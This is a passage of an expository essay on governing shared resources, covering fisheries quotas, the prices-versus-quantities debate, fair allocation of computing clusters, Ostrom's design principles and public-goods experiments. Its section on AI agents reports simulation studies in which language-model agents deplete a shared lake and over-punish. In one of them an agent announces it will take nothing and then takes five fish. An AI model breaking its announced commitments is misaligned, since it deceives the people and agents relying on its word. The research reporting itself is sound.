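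Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra tonne falls. If each extra tonne brings 4 less benefit than the one before, missing the target matters a lot, and the charge does worse than the order by 6 on average. If the benefit falls by only 0.25 a tonne, the exact amount hardly matters, and the charge does better by 1.5 because the factories clean more when cleaning is cheap.

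Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

Here *C*″ is how fast the cost of one more unit rises and *B*″, a negative number, is how fast its benefit falls. σ² measures how uncertain the authority is about the cost of one more unit. A quantity limit is better when the benefit falls faster than the cost rises. Uncertainty about the benefit does not appear in the formula if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs.

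Weitzman gave the examples of a river about to become unfit for swimming and a level of defence that just neutralizes an opponent's offence. He wrote that it is unwise to "fool around" with prices in such cases. He also imagined an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering every airline to send some would be inefficient, because sending planes costs some airlines more than others, but offering a price could be disastrous if too few planes came.

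Prices do better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because a single price leads the producers with the lowest costs to produce the most. This is an advantage with ordinary factories, but where ruthlessness lowers a producer's costs, it shifts the resource toward the ruthless. Weitzman's formula counts total benefits and costs, so it doesn't show who gets the resource.

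Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman later found a tax on catches beats tradable quotas when nobody knows how many young fish a stock will produce, even though the danger of a collapse seems to favor a cap. Fish cost more to catch as they become scarcer, so boats that pay the right tax might stop when 50 fish are left, whether the year began with 80 or 150. A fixed quota of 65, the average catch under that tax, would leave only 15 in the bad year. The tax's advantage depends on thin stocks being expensive to fish. Where fish gather in dense, easy-to-find schools, the last ones may be nearly as cheap to catch as the first.

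Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that competing jurisdictions can each still use the formula to choose a tool, provided that their uncertainties are independent. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* disputes the formula's use for long-lasting pollution, where a new technology changes both the value and the cost of cleaning up. It argues that the relative size of those two changes matters as much as the slopes do.

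### Where competition goes when an input is limited

Regulators often choose a tool based on what they can measure rather than on Weitzman's formula. Weitzman mentioned open-pit mines, where nobody can easily record how much pollution seeps into nearby streams, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the right equipment.

In the skippers' contest, a strict limit on hours works about as well as equal quotas. If the authority limits each skipper to 0.1 units of effort, less than half of what the careful one chose on his own, both use the full allowance and split the catch equally. The careful skipper makes 0.40 and the ruthless one 0.45, both more than in the race.

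If hours are fixed but engine size is not, the two skippers will compete in horsepower, because a bigger engine gets a boat to the fish sooner. If engines cost them both the same, they will together spend half the value of the catch on engines, slightly more than they wasted before, but they will still share the fish equally. If they compete instead in something the ruthless skipper minds less, such as overloading the boat, he will get his two thirds back. An input limit can therefore change who gets the resource even if it doesn't stop the waste, as long as it pushes users to compete in ways that are about equally hard on everyone. Competition in spending often doesn't meet this condition, since some users can borrow more cheaply than others.

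When Alaska became a state in 1959, it banned large stationary traps for salmon, which were efficient and took most of the catch. According to Deacon and colleagues, 6,000 more people then entered the fishery and its profits fell. In 1973 the state fixed the number of licences, which gave them a market value, but licence holders kept competing through their boats and gear. Regulators also set rules on gear, seasons and fishing areas. Each such rule leaves something else unlimited, and catching a fish costs more as the rules accumulate.

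### Taxing one kind of user

The rules so far treat every user alike. A levy on the ruthless skipper alone would be more precise. If he paid 0.5 an hour and his rival paid nothing, both would face an hourly cost of 1 and each would take half the catch. Subsidizing the careful skipper by 0.5 an hour would also equalize their shares, but both would fish more, and their effort would consume three quarters of the catch's value, compared with 44% with neither a levy nor a subsidy.

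Bostrom considers the same choice for a society of software minds, where those that give up consciousness and leisure outcompete those that keep them. He looks first at preventing ruthless minds from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop random changes when a mind copies itself, but new combinations of skills, new ideas and ordinary growing up could all turn a harmless mind into a ruthless one. Some people alive today would probably choose to become ruthless minds if they could. To rule out such minds completely, a society might have to ban experiments and freeze its own development, which Bostrom finds undesirable in itself.

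Bostrom therefore prefers to change incentives. A ban on outsourcing mental work to unconscious modules would be crude, because he assumes outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. A tax on outsourcing, combined with a subsidy for minds that keep their own abilities, would let outsourcing continue where it brings the greatest returns. The authority could set the tax high enough for the subsidized minds to keep thriving. Bostrom would ban only the most dangerous types outright. He also suggests limiting what unconscious agents may own, but he doesn't want to eliminate them all, since many would be harmless or useful.

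The tax may not need to be high. If ruthless users' holdings grow by 10% a period and everyone else's by 9%, taxing a tenth of the ruthless users' gains is enough to stop their share from rising. The tax also raises money from the extra growth, which a ban would forgo.

Deciding who owes the tax is harder. If the tax is on ruthless people, somebody has to judge character, and any user who can pass for careful escapes it. An inspector might be able to observe an act, such as outsourcing or spending an hour at sea in a storm. A tax on the act also applies to careful users who occasionally do the same thing, but only for those occasions.

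### How to divide a computing cluster

In a data center, many users want time on the same machines, and the operator can control exactly how much each one gets. Users don't have to race for it, but they may lie about what they need. Ghodsi and colleagues, computer scientists at Berkeley, collected real examples. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, say 80% of the time, so users kept them busy with loops that did nothing. A cloud provider had separate limits for two kinds of task, and users who found one limit too low disguised their work as the other kind.

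With a single resource, the standard solution gives every user an equal share and redistributes whatever anyone doesn't need. What counts as equal is less obvious when one user mainly needs processors and another mainly needs memory. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes comparing users by their dominant resource, the one of which they need the largest fraction. The rule gives every user the same share of their own dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

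Their example is a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ann's tasks (the names are added here) needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is one ninth of the processors and two ninths of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. Each of Bob's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so his dominant resource is processors. The rule lets Ann run three tasks, using 3 processors and 12 GB, and Bob two, using 6 processors and 2 GB. Each gets two thirds of their dominant resource. All the processors are in use, and 4 GB of memory is left over. If the operator had instead given each of them half the cluster, Ann could have run only 2.25 tasks and Bob 1.5.

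Suppose Ann now exaggerates and claims that each task needs 6 GB. The rule raises both dominant shares to three quarters. Ann receives 13.5 GB but only 2.25 processors, so she can run 2.25 of her real tasks instead of three. If she instead claims to need 2 processors per task, both shares fall to one half, and she can again run only 2.25 tasks. Doubling both stated needs changes nothing, because the rule depends only on the ratio between them.

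No lie lets a user run more tasks, at least when everybody needs some of every resource and tasks can run in fractions. If the lie lowers the common share, the liar gets less of her own dominant resource than before. If it doesn't, everyone else still gets at least as much of every resource, including the one that ran out, so she can't get more of that one.

Some plausible alternatives lack this protection. An economist might give Ann and Bob each half of everything and let them trade at market prices. Bob would then end up with 55% of the processors if he were honest, but 60% if he claimed to need 2 GB per task instead of 1.

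Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, extended the guarantee to users with different entitlements, to users who don't need every resource, and to groups who coordinate their lies. They also showed that with *m* resources, the rule can produce as little as about 1/*m* of the greatest possible total benefit. No rule that prevents gains from lying can guarantee more, and neither can any rule that makes each user at least as well off as under an equal split.

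The guarantee becomes weaker when tasks cannot be divided. For example, a scheduler might have ten processors and always run the next task for the user with the smallest share so far. An honest user's tasks need one processor each, and a dishonest user bundles his into tasks that need nine. Once the honest user has one processor, the scheduler gives the other nine to the dishonest user, because he has none. Parkes and colleagues proved that when tasks are indivisible, no rule can protect against lying, be fully efficient and guarantee an equal split all at once. Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, also found that users can get more from the original algorithm by inflating their demands, and designed a faster algorithm that favors small requests.

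Splitting resources between machines can also make the rule's allocation impossible. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, divided the same 9 processors and 18 GB between two machines, one with 1 processor and 14 GB and the other with 8 processors and 4 GB. Ann can then run only one task on each machine, not the three tasks in total that the rule allots her. They adapted the rule to work across separate machines while keeping most of its properties.

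Despite these problems, the original rule remains the usual starting point. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) still evaluates methods by the same standards, including that no user should prefer another's allocation. The rule's main attraction for preventing capture is that a user who would give up sleep, safety or honesty for more processors gets the same share as one who wouldn't.

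### One user who appears as ten

Equal shares protect careful users only if the authority can count users correctly. If one of two users registers under ten names, the authority counts eleven users and gives him ten elevenths of the resource, about 91%. The honest user gets 9%, far less than the third that the careful skipper kept in an open race.

Dominant resource fairness has the same weakness. If Bob poses as ten users with the same needs, he gets 95% of the processors, and Ann can run less than half a task instead of three. The proof that users can't gain by exaggerating their needs doesn't help her, because none of the ten has lied about what a task needs.

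Splitting is useless under several of the other rules. In the skippers' race, ten boats with one owner catch no more than one boat that puts in the same total effort. An hourly levy totals the same however many names the hours are under. Grandfathered quotas are safe too, because ten names would have to share one catch history. Equal quotas and share ceilings do the most to limit a ruthless user's lead, but they are also the most exposed to splitting. Under a 5% ceiling, a user with ten false names can hold half the quota.

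One defence is to charge for each name. With a fee of 0.06, the dishonest user would stop at three names, because a fourth would raise his share by only 0.05. He would still get three quarters of the resource. A fee of 0.2 would keep him to one name, but the honest user would have to pay it too, and refunding it to each registered name would remove the deterrent. Another defence is to give an entitlement to each owner instead of each account, so that ten accounts with one owner together count as one user. This requires knowing who controls each account.

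Agents that can copy themselves pose a harder version of the problem, since the copies may be separate individuals and not false names. Bostrom points out that a program guaranteeing software minds a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt if they could reproduce without limit, even if the economy grew extremely fast. Checking identities would not help, because each copy would be a new claimant. The authority would have to limit copying, or give each original mind and all its copies one fixed share to divide among themselves.

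## Can the users of a commons police one another?

Most of the rules in the last section need an authority that can set quotas, collect a levy or count users. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that this authority had to come from outside, because they doubted that people who shared a resource could organize themselves to limit its use. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many groups that had done so. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) compared canals, pastures, forests and fisheries that users had managed for generations with others where they had failed. Ten years later, *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) still reported that many self-governing communities succeed for long periods while others do nothing to stop overuse.

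### A fishery that takes turns

One of her successes is Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, where fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they listed the usable sites, spaced so that one net wouldn't block the fish from the next, and began drawing lots for them every September. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, when the fish reverse their migration and the boats start moving west. According to the SES Library, a collection of case studies at Arizona State University, the fishers deposit the agreement with the mayor and the local gendarme. If there are more boats than sites, some skippers draw blanks and spend those days resting, mending nets or fishing with long lines.

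If twelve boats took turns at ten sites, each boat would get the best site one day in twelve. A skipper who sailed at three in the morning to reach it first would gain nothing, because it would belong to somebody else that day. If he set his net there anyway, he would soon meet the skipper whose turn it was, who would have a stronger reason to turn up than any inspector. The others would probably take that skipper's side, since each of them would need the same protection on another day.

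The rotation takes away the advantage of racing, but it doesn't cap the catch. If every boat bought better nets, the fishers could still ruin the stock while sharing it equally.

### Eight principles and a test of them

Ostrom found that the lasting cases shared eight features of how their rules worked, which she called design principles, though no single rule appeared in all of them. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 later studies. They split three of the principles in two and recorded which ones were present in each of 77 cases. The totals below vary because many case reports didn't cover every principle.

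| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Limits on use suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
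| 4. Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Local groups are part of larger layers of organization | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

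The gap is largest for monitors who answer to the users. Two forests in Nepal show why this might matter. In Jylachitti, every household helped pay two guards and the users supervised them. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

These figures don't prove that the principles cause success. One study of 95 Indian forests found that forests in poor condition were more likely to have guards, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest has deteriorated. Researchers who admire Ostrom might also be inclined to find support for her principles. But the studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more than the studies that set out to evaluate them, which makes this bias less likely.

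Cox and colleagues counted a case as successful if its users had managed the resource well over the long term, so a village where one family held most of the water could qualify. This is a more serious limitation for the question of capture. They come closest to measuring who gets what when they test the rule that benefits should match contributions, and only 22 cases had enough information for that test.

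### How the principles restrain a ruthless member

Three of the principles apply directly to ruthless users. Boundaries stop outsiders from taking what careful members leave behind. They also make expulsion a real threat, since a fisher loses little by being expelled from a ground that anyone may fish.

The more likely rule-breakers are to be caught, the smaller the penalty needed to deter them. Suppose a skipper gains 100 by fishing out of turn. If an inspector catches him one time in twenty, only a fine above 2,000 will deter him, and a fine that large could ruin somebody who misread the list of turns. If his neighbours catch him nine times in ten, a fine of 112 is enough. Users can sometimes monitor one another this closely with little extra effort. In one Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one block of fields at a time, so anyone who takes extra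 water does it in front of the people waiting for theirs.

The last section's tax on ruthless users required somebody to judge who was ruthless. Penalties that rise with each offence partly avoid this problem, because the group needs only a record of what each user did. A careful farmer who takes water against the rules once in a bad drought pays a small fine and stays in the group. A farmer who is willing to keep paying fines in order to take water has to pay more each time.

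Some researchers doubt that penalties are needed in close-knit communities. Frances Cleaver, who studied water use in Zimbabwe's Nkayi district, found that people preferred to spend their time negotiating. The village that seemed to manage its water best also stood out for its shared labour, farming and cheerful social occasions. Negotiation may well work among people who care what their neighbours think, but a ruthless user may not care.

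Ostrom's account of Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, shows what happens when one of these elements is missing. Crews there hauled long nets from the beach, and an elaborate rotation gave every net a fair turn at the best spot. But the village didn't limit the number of nets, and each new net got its own place in the rotation. If there are twenty nets, a family with one gets 5% of the turns, and adding a second raises its share to 9.5%. Families kept adding nets until the village had far more than it could use profitably. A law was supposed to limit them, but people with political influence kept officials from enforcing it. The rotation settled whose turn it was, but the extra nets still wasted much of the fishery's value, as Gordon's thirty boats did.

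### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Villages that talk a lot often punish offenders too, so case studies can't easily separate the effects of talking from those of punishment. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) separated them in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, using groups of eight students. In each round, the students divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. The shared investment works like Gordon's fishery, with tokens in place of boats.

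When each student had 25 tokens a round and nobody could talk, the groups earned 21% of the greatest possible surplus from the shared investment. Groups that could talk between rounds earned 73%, even though nothing enforced their agreements. In another version, students couldn't talk but could pay a fee to fine one another. They overused the resource somewhat less, but the fees and fines outweighed the gain, leaving them with 9%. Groups that talked, agreed on a plan and chose their own system of fines did best. They kept about 90% and rarely had to fine anyone.

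Fines without an agreement did more harm than good in that experiment. A much larger one showed that punishment can be used against the people it is meant to protect. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a public goods game, in which players choose how much to give to a common project instead of how much to take from a common resource. Each player in a group of four got 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token given to the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four.

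If all four players give all their tokens, each earns 32. If one player keeps all his tokens while the other three give all of theirs, he earns 44 and they each earn 24. In one version of the game, players could then punish each other by paying one token to take three from someone. The three contributors could cancel the 12 tokens the free rider gained by spending four tokens together, though each would prefer that the other two paid. But the free rider could punish at the same price, spending four tokens to take 12 from a contributor.

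In some cities, players did punish contributors. These are the average contributions, out of 20, in six of the 16:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in eleven cities and had no clear effect in the other five. The more a city's players punished people who had given at least as much as they had, the less that city contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge seems to explain much of this. Players didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors, and in many cities players who had just been punished retaliated against them.

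This kind of punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that private punishment works best alongside good courts and police and can't simply replace them. Their evidence is one group of students per city and a correlation across 16 places, so it can't show what causes the differences. The game also left out most of what Ostrom thought mattered. The players were anonymous strangers with no agreed rule about how much to give, so a player who lost tokens couldn't be sure what he had done wrong, whereas a farmer who takes water out of turn knows which rule he broke.

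### AI agents as users

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models act as fishers who share a lake and decide each month how many tons of fish to catch. In two other versions, they graze sheep on a shared pasture or run factories that pollute. Most groups destroyed the resource. The models tested are now long out of date, but researchers still build on the simulation.

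Newer agents have also broken their word in such games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents announced how much they would catch before fishing. One agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take nothing, then took five fish because the others had left room to catch more without collapsing the lake. Not every broken promise was selfish. In another game, the same model announced two fish but took none, in case the others caught too many. But agents that break their word make talk less effective, and talk had been very useful to Ostrom's students.

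*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the option to punish makes models cooperate. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could do neither, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 18.7, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, averaged only 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

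The paper's title presents reasoning as the problem, but its results are less clear. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned for longer: 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. At the medium setting it always joined the group with punishment and never gave five tokens or fewer, but still contributed only a little over half of its tokens. To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

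More recent experiments found that punishment can backfire among AI agents, as it did in some of Herrmann and colleagues' cities. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a version of the same four-player game with small open-weight models. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and didn't change in the two that never punished anyone. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of the AI agents. The agents punished high contributors more, but not out of revenge, since being punished in one round had almost no bearing on how much they punished in the next.

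Bin Tareaf's other results are a reason not to generalize about AI agents from any of these games. In a related game, reversing the order in which the two possible actions were listed cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. At least one model kept contributing heavily only under the threat of punishment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards for the group's results. Without punishment, its contributions peaked at 81% of the maximum possible after 100 training steps, then fell to 31% by step 150. With punishment, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

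In those experiments the researchers supplied the punishment. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that AI agents agreed on among themselves with rules from an automated search for whatever worked best. The search produced a rule that players should spend a token to punish anyone who gave less than ten. One group of agents required everyone to contribute at least 1% of their wealth and declared that any shortfall would be deducted automatically, though the simulation had no way to deduct it. The paper describes self-governing groups as reluctant to make rules that penalize their own members.

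### Larger groups

Villagers who share a canal can usually see what their neighbours are doing. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose members cannot see this. They asked three language models to write strategies for managing a shared resource, some to help the group and others to help themselves. In each round, a player could take a restrained amount or twice as much, and saw only how many others had held back. Players could not talk to or punish one another. After each set of games, they tended to copy whoever had earned more.

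In groups of four, 56% of players ended up with cooperative strategies, and the groups achieved 91% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, only 19% did, and welfare fell to 15%.

The difference arises partly because a player who overuses the resource bears more of the harm himself in a small group. If everyone holds back, the resource recovers fully each round. If one player takes double, it is about 16% smaller in the next round in a group of four, but less than 1% smaller in a group of 64. His advantage over each restrained player is the same in both groups. Small groups also vary more, and some consist entirely of cooperators, who do well enough for others to copy them.

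Willis and colleagues deliberately left out most of what Ostrom's villages relied on, so their results are not evidence against self-government in large groups that can monitor their members. Ostrom's eighth principle is one way to build such groups. Farmers on each branch of a canal watch one another, and the branches deal with each other as units. Of Ostrom's principles, though, this one had the weakest association with success in Cox and colleagues' cases.

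### Outsiders who move on

Local penalties work on people who expect to come back. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) describes fishing fleets and buyers that don't expect to return, and calls them "roving bandits", a term borrowed from the economist Mancur Olson. UMaine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* explains that these long-distance harvesters, and the markets behind them, have no local connection to a fishery and so no reason to conserve it.

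Suppose a bay can yield fish worth 100 every year, or 600 once if somebody strips it. A local fisher who expects to stay for ten years earns more by holding back. A roving fleet earns more by taking the 600 and moving to the next bay, as long as there are bays left to strip. A small fine for a first offence does little to deter a crew that won't return to commit a second, and neither does expulsion, because the crew already plans to leave. If local fishers expect the fleet to arrive, they have a reason to strip the bay first.

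Fast exploitation makes the problem worse. Berkes and colleagues wrote that it can deplete marine stocks faster than regulators can respond. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), they added that a small local stock may vanish before anyone notices a problem, so the rules have to be in place before the resource is at risk. Alanya's fishers took years to work out their rotation by trial and error, and a village facing a roving fleet may not have that long.

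Local rights over a fishing ground help only if somebody can keep the fleet out, which often takes a coast guard, state quotas or trade measures. In *Linkages and multilevel systems for matching governance and ecology*, Berkes used the bandits to show why marine resources need management at several levels. Something similar has happened online. Willis and colleagues mention AI crawlers that accidentally knocked some small code-hosting websites offline while competing to download training data from them. The crawlers' operators could move on to other sites.

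### Members who can't be expelled

Other ruthless users can't be expelled. A farmer who owns land upstream, for example, can stay however much water he takes. His neighbours can fine him, but the fine works only if he pays it or somebody can make him pay. This problem doesn't arise in the laboratory, because the computer deducts the tokens.

At Chilika Lake in India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began competing for the fish in the 1990s. The communities could not exclude them or settle the dispute, and in 1999 the conflict turned violent and four community members were shot. Ruthless competitors may also be powerful members of the community itself. Critics cited by Cox and colleagues warn that such people can take over a village's decision-making while the village still appears to govern itself, much as influential people in Mawelle blocked the limit on nets.

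A group with the power to expel a member may not use it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five AI agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as computer code and vote on them. The simulation enforced any law that a majority approved. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that got through all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with self-government, although this gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, self-government hardly helped, and 2.5% of groups succeeded.

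The agents often proposed expelling somebody but almost never approved it. When the voters could see in advance who would be expelled, only 1.6% of such laws passed. Rehm then varied the timing of one expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when it removed a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when it put the removal off until a future crisis. These expulsions were meant only to reduce the number of mouths to feed, not to punish cheating, so a group might be more willing to expel a member who had broken the rules. Letting a single agent enact laws without a vote raised the success rate only to 15%. Starting the group with savings raised it to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of those eleven successful runs.

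## Did fishing quotas stop the race for fish?

Many fisheries had a cap on the total catch for decades before anyone divided it into quotas. In the halibut fishery off Alaska, the International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), created by a treaty between the United States and Canada, set the total catch each year, but anyone with a boat could buy an American licence. The season near Kodiak lasted about 150 days in 1970, according to *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (Pautzke and Oliver, 1997). By 1990 the fishery opened only three or four times a year, for one or two days each time, although the stock was in good shape.

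The Los Angeles Times' *A Catch as Catch Can Fish Plan* (1992) describes one of these openings. About 4,000 boats started fishing at noon and had to stop at noon the next day. They landed some 27 million pounds, 60% of the year's allowance for the Gulf of Alaska. The openings went ahead in any weather. During a storm the year before, a Coast Guard officer had logged 13 distress calls in an hour, and many skippers ignored them because stopping to help could have cost them a year's income. One boat came in with 70,000 pounds of halibut, 15,000 of them spoiled. Fishermen and regulators agreed that 200 boats or fewer could have caught the whole allowance at a normal pace.

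The race also made the cap harder to enforce. Officials had to guess how much the fleet would catch in a day, and they guessed wrong in more than half of the openings in recent years. Crews in a hurry also abandoned fishing lines on the seabed, where the hooks kept catching fish. Pautzke and Oliver cite an estimate that lost gear killed almost 2 million pounds of halibut in 1990.

Canada's halibut fishery also became a race for fish before it adopted quotas. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a fisherman who also sat on the halibut commission recalled that the season fell from 60 days to six within about ten years. In one storm around 1987, the fleet lost nine boats and three people died. He added that an open-access halibut fishery further south still had ten-hour openings.

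### The whaling cap

Antarctic whaling had a similar race under a much worse cap. After the Second World War, governments limited the catch of large baleen whales to 16,000 "blue whale units" a season, each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The limit covered all the fleets together, and hunting stopped once they reached it, so a company's share depended on how fast it killed whales. Companies bought more and faster catcher boats, and the season shrank from about four months to about two by the mid-1950s.

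Counting the catch in blue whale units caused further damage. A blue whale counted for as much as six sei whales, so a gunner had good reason to chase any blue whale he saw, however rare they had become. The fleets kept hunting even when blue whales were scarce, because they could fill the limit with fin whales. In 1962 the whaling nations finally agreed to divide the limit among themselves, but by then it was so far above what the stocks could support that the fleets couldn't find enough whales to fill it.

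The Soviet fleet also falsified its reports. From the late 1940s to the early 1970s, it killed about 48,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere and declared about 2,700, as Russian biologists revealed in the 1990s. It killed about 25,000 of them in two seasons, between 1959 and 1961. Whalers at shore stations in Australia and New Zealand, who hunted the same humpbacks on migration, soon had too few left to hunt, and the stations closed. International observers didn't sail with the factory ships until 1972. Until then, the cap restrained only the fleets that chose to obey it, and the Soviet fleet could kill the whales they spared.

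### What a quota changes for a skipper

Alaska's halibut and sablefish quotas, which took effect in 1995, let holders catch their share at any time between mid-March and mid-November. They could wait for calm weather, ice their fish properly and land them when the price was good. Before then, Canadian fishermen, who already had quotas, were selling fresh halibut while most of Alaska's had to be frozen. Pautzke and Oliver mention an Anchorage supermarket that sold the two side by side, at $10.99 a pound for the Canadian fish and $4.99 for the Alaskan.

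Quotas affect safety by changing how much a skipper loses when he waits out bad weather. Before quotas, the main sablefish season off the US West Coast lasted about eight days. A skipper who stayed in port for a two-day gale lost a quarter of it, and his rivals caught the fish he would have taken. Under quotas the season lasts 214 days, so the same delay uses up less than 1% of it and doesn't reduce his catch. He can therefore act more cautiously even if he minds the danger no more than before.

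Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan (*A Safer Catch?*, 2022) used daily records of which boats sailed and which stayed in port to estimate how much expected revenue it took to get a boat to start a trip on a windy day. For small-scale scallop boats in the Atlantic, the figure was about $2,300 under open access. It fell to $1,500 during a two-year transition, when the fishery had a quarterly catch cap and closed whenever the fleet reached it. It rose to $6,000 once the boats had individual quotas. The cap alone seems to have made skippers slightly more willing to take risks, and the quotas much less willing.

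As in the earlier model, the prospect of quotas based on past catches can make the race worse before it ends. Pautzke and Oliver describe how this happened in American fisheries. Closing a fishery to newcomers required long public analysis, and while officials deliberated, many boats entered to build up a catch history. In 1983 the regional fishery council voted to bar newcomers from the halibut fishery for three years. The White House budget office acknowledged that speculators had been entering since 1978 but objected to the plan, partly to protect fishermen's economic liberties, and the Secretary of Commerce rejected it. Alaska eventually based each owner's halibut quota on his best five years between 1984 and 1990, when the race was fiercest.

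### Fishing in dangerous winds

The most direct evidence on whether skippers stopped sacrificing safety comes from studies of the weather they sailed in. Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz (2016) examined the West Coast sablefish fishery, which moved fully to quotas in 2001. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016), they found that fishing on the windiest days fell by 79%. Pfeiffer explained that in a race, any delay "results in the fish being taken by someone else".

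The Coast Guard's reported rate of safety incidents in the fishery also fell, by 87%. That figure is weaker evidence, since it only compares the years before and after the change, and fishing was becoming safer for other reasons. A 1988 law, for example, had made safety training and emergency equipment compulsory.

Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan extended the work to eight American fisheries. Where they could, they compared each one with a similar fishery that hadn't changed its rules, to allow for trends that affected both. For sablefish, they found that the rate of trips on windy days fell by about 40%, less than in the original study. The table shows the change in this rate and the season length for each fishery.

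| Fishery | Season before quotas | Season after | Change in windy-day trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 days | 214 days | −40% |
| Alaska snow and Tanner crab | 16 days | 229 days | −44% |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper | 99 days | 365 days | −37% |
| Gulf of Mexico grouper and tilefish | 365 days | 365 days | −28% |
| Atlantic scallops, small-scale boats | 365 days | 365 days | −24% |
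| Alaska red king crab | 4.5 days | 93 days | No clear change |
| Pacific whiting | 161 days | 199 days | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365 days | 365 days | More than +50% |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. The crab fisheries had no suitable comparison, and the Gulf and groundfish fisheries may already have been following different trends from the fisheries they were compared with. The threshold for "windy" was also modest, and in most of the Atlantic and West Coast fisheries it was an average of more than 7.5 metres a second, or about 17 miles an hour, at the port of departure. Still, five of the eight fisheries changed in the expected direction, including the three whose seasons gained the most days.

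In most of the fisheries, boats that fished both before and after the change became more cautious. Pfeiffer and colleagues found much the same results when they looked only at these boats, so reckless boats selling out and leaving doesn't seem to explain most of the shift. This suggests that much of the apparent ruthlessness was a response to the rules, which makes it easier to remedy than a fixed trait would be.

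The exceptions have plausible explanations. King crab boats were rushing to finish before the snow crab season, and many whiting boats had to leave for the pollock fishery in Alaska. Petesch and Pfeiffer (2019) found in *Impacts of Rationalization on Exposure to High Winds in Alaska's Crab Fisheries* that windy-day fishing for king crab had even increased, because boats with more freedom over timing shifted toward the winter months.

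Groundfish trawlers weren't racing before quotas. A separate catch limit for every two months kept them at sea for more days than they would have chosen. With quotas, they fished on fewer days and were more willing to go out in bad weather. Many of them also fished for crab, shrimp and salmon, where nobody had a secure share, so quotas may have freed them to hurry through their groundfish and compete there.

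### Did seasons lengthen in general?

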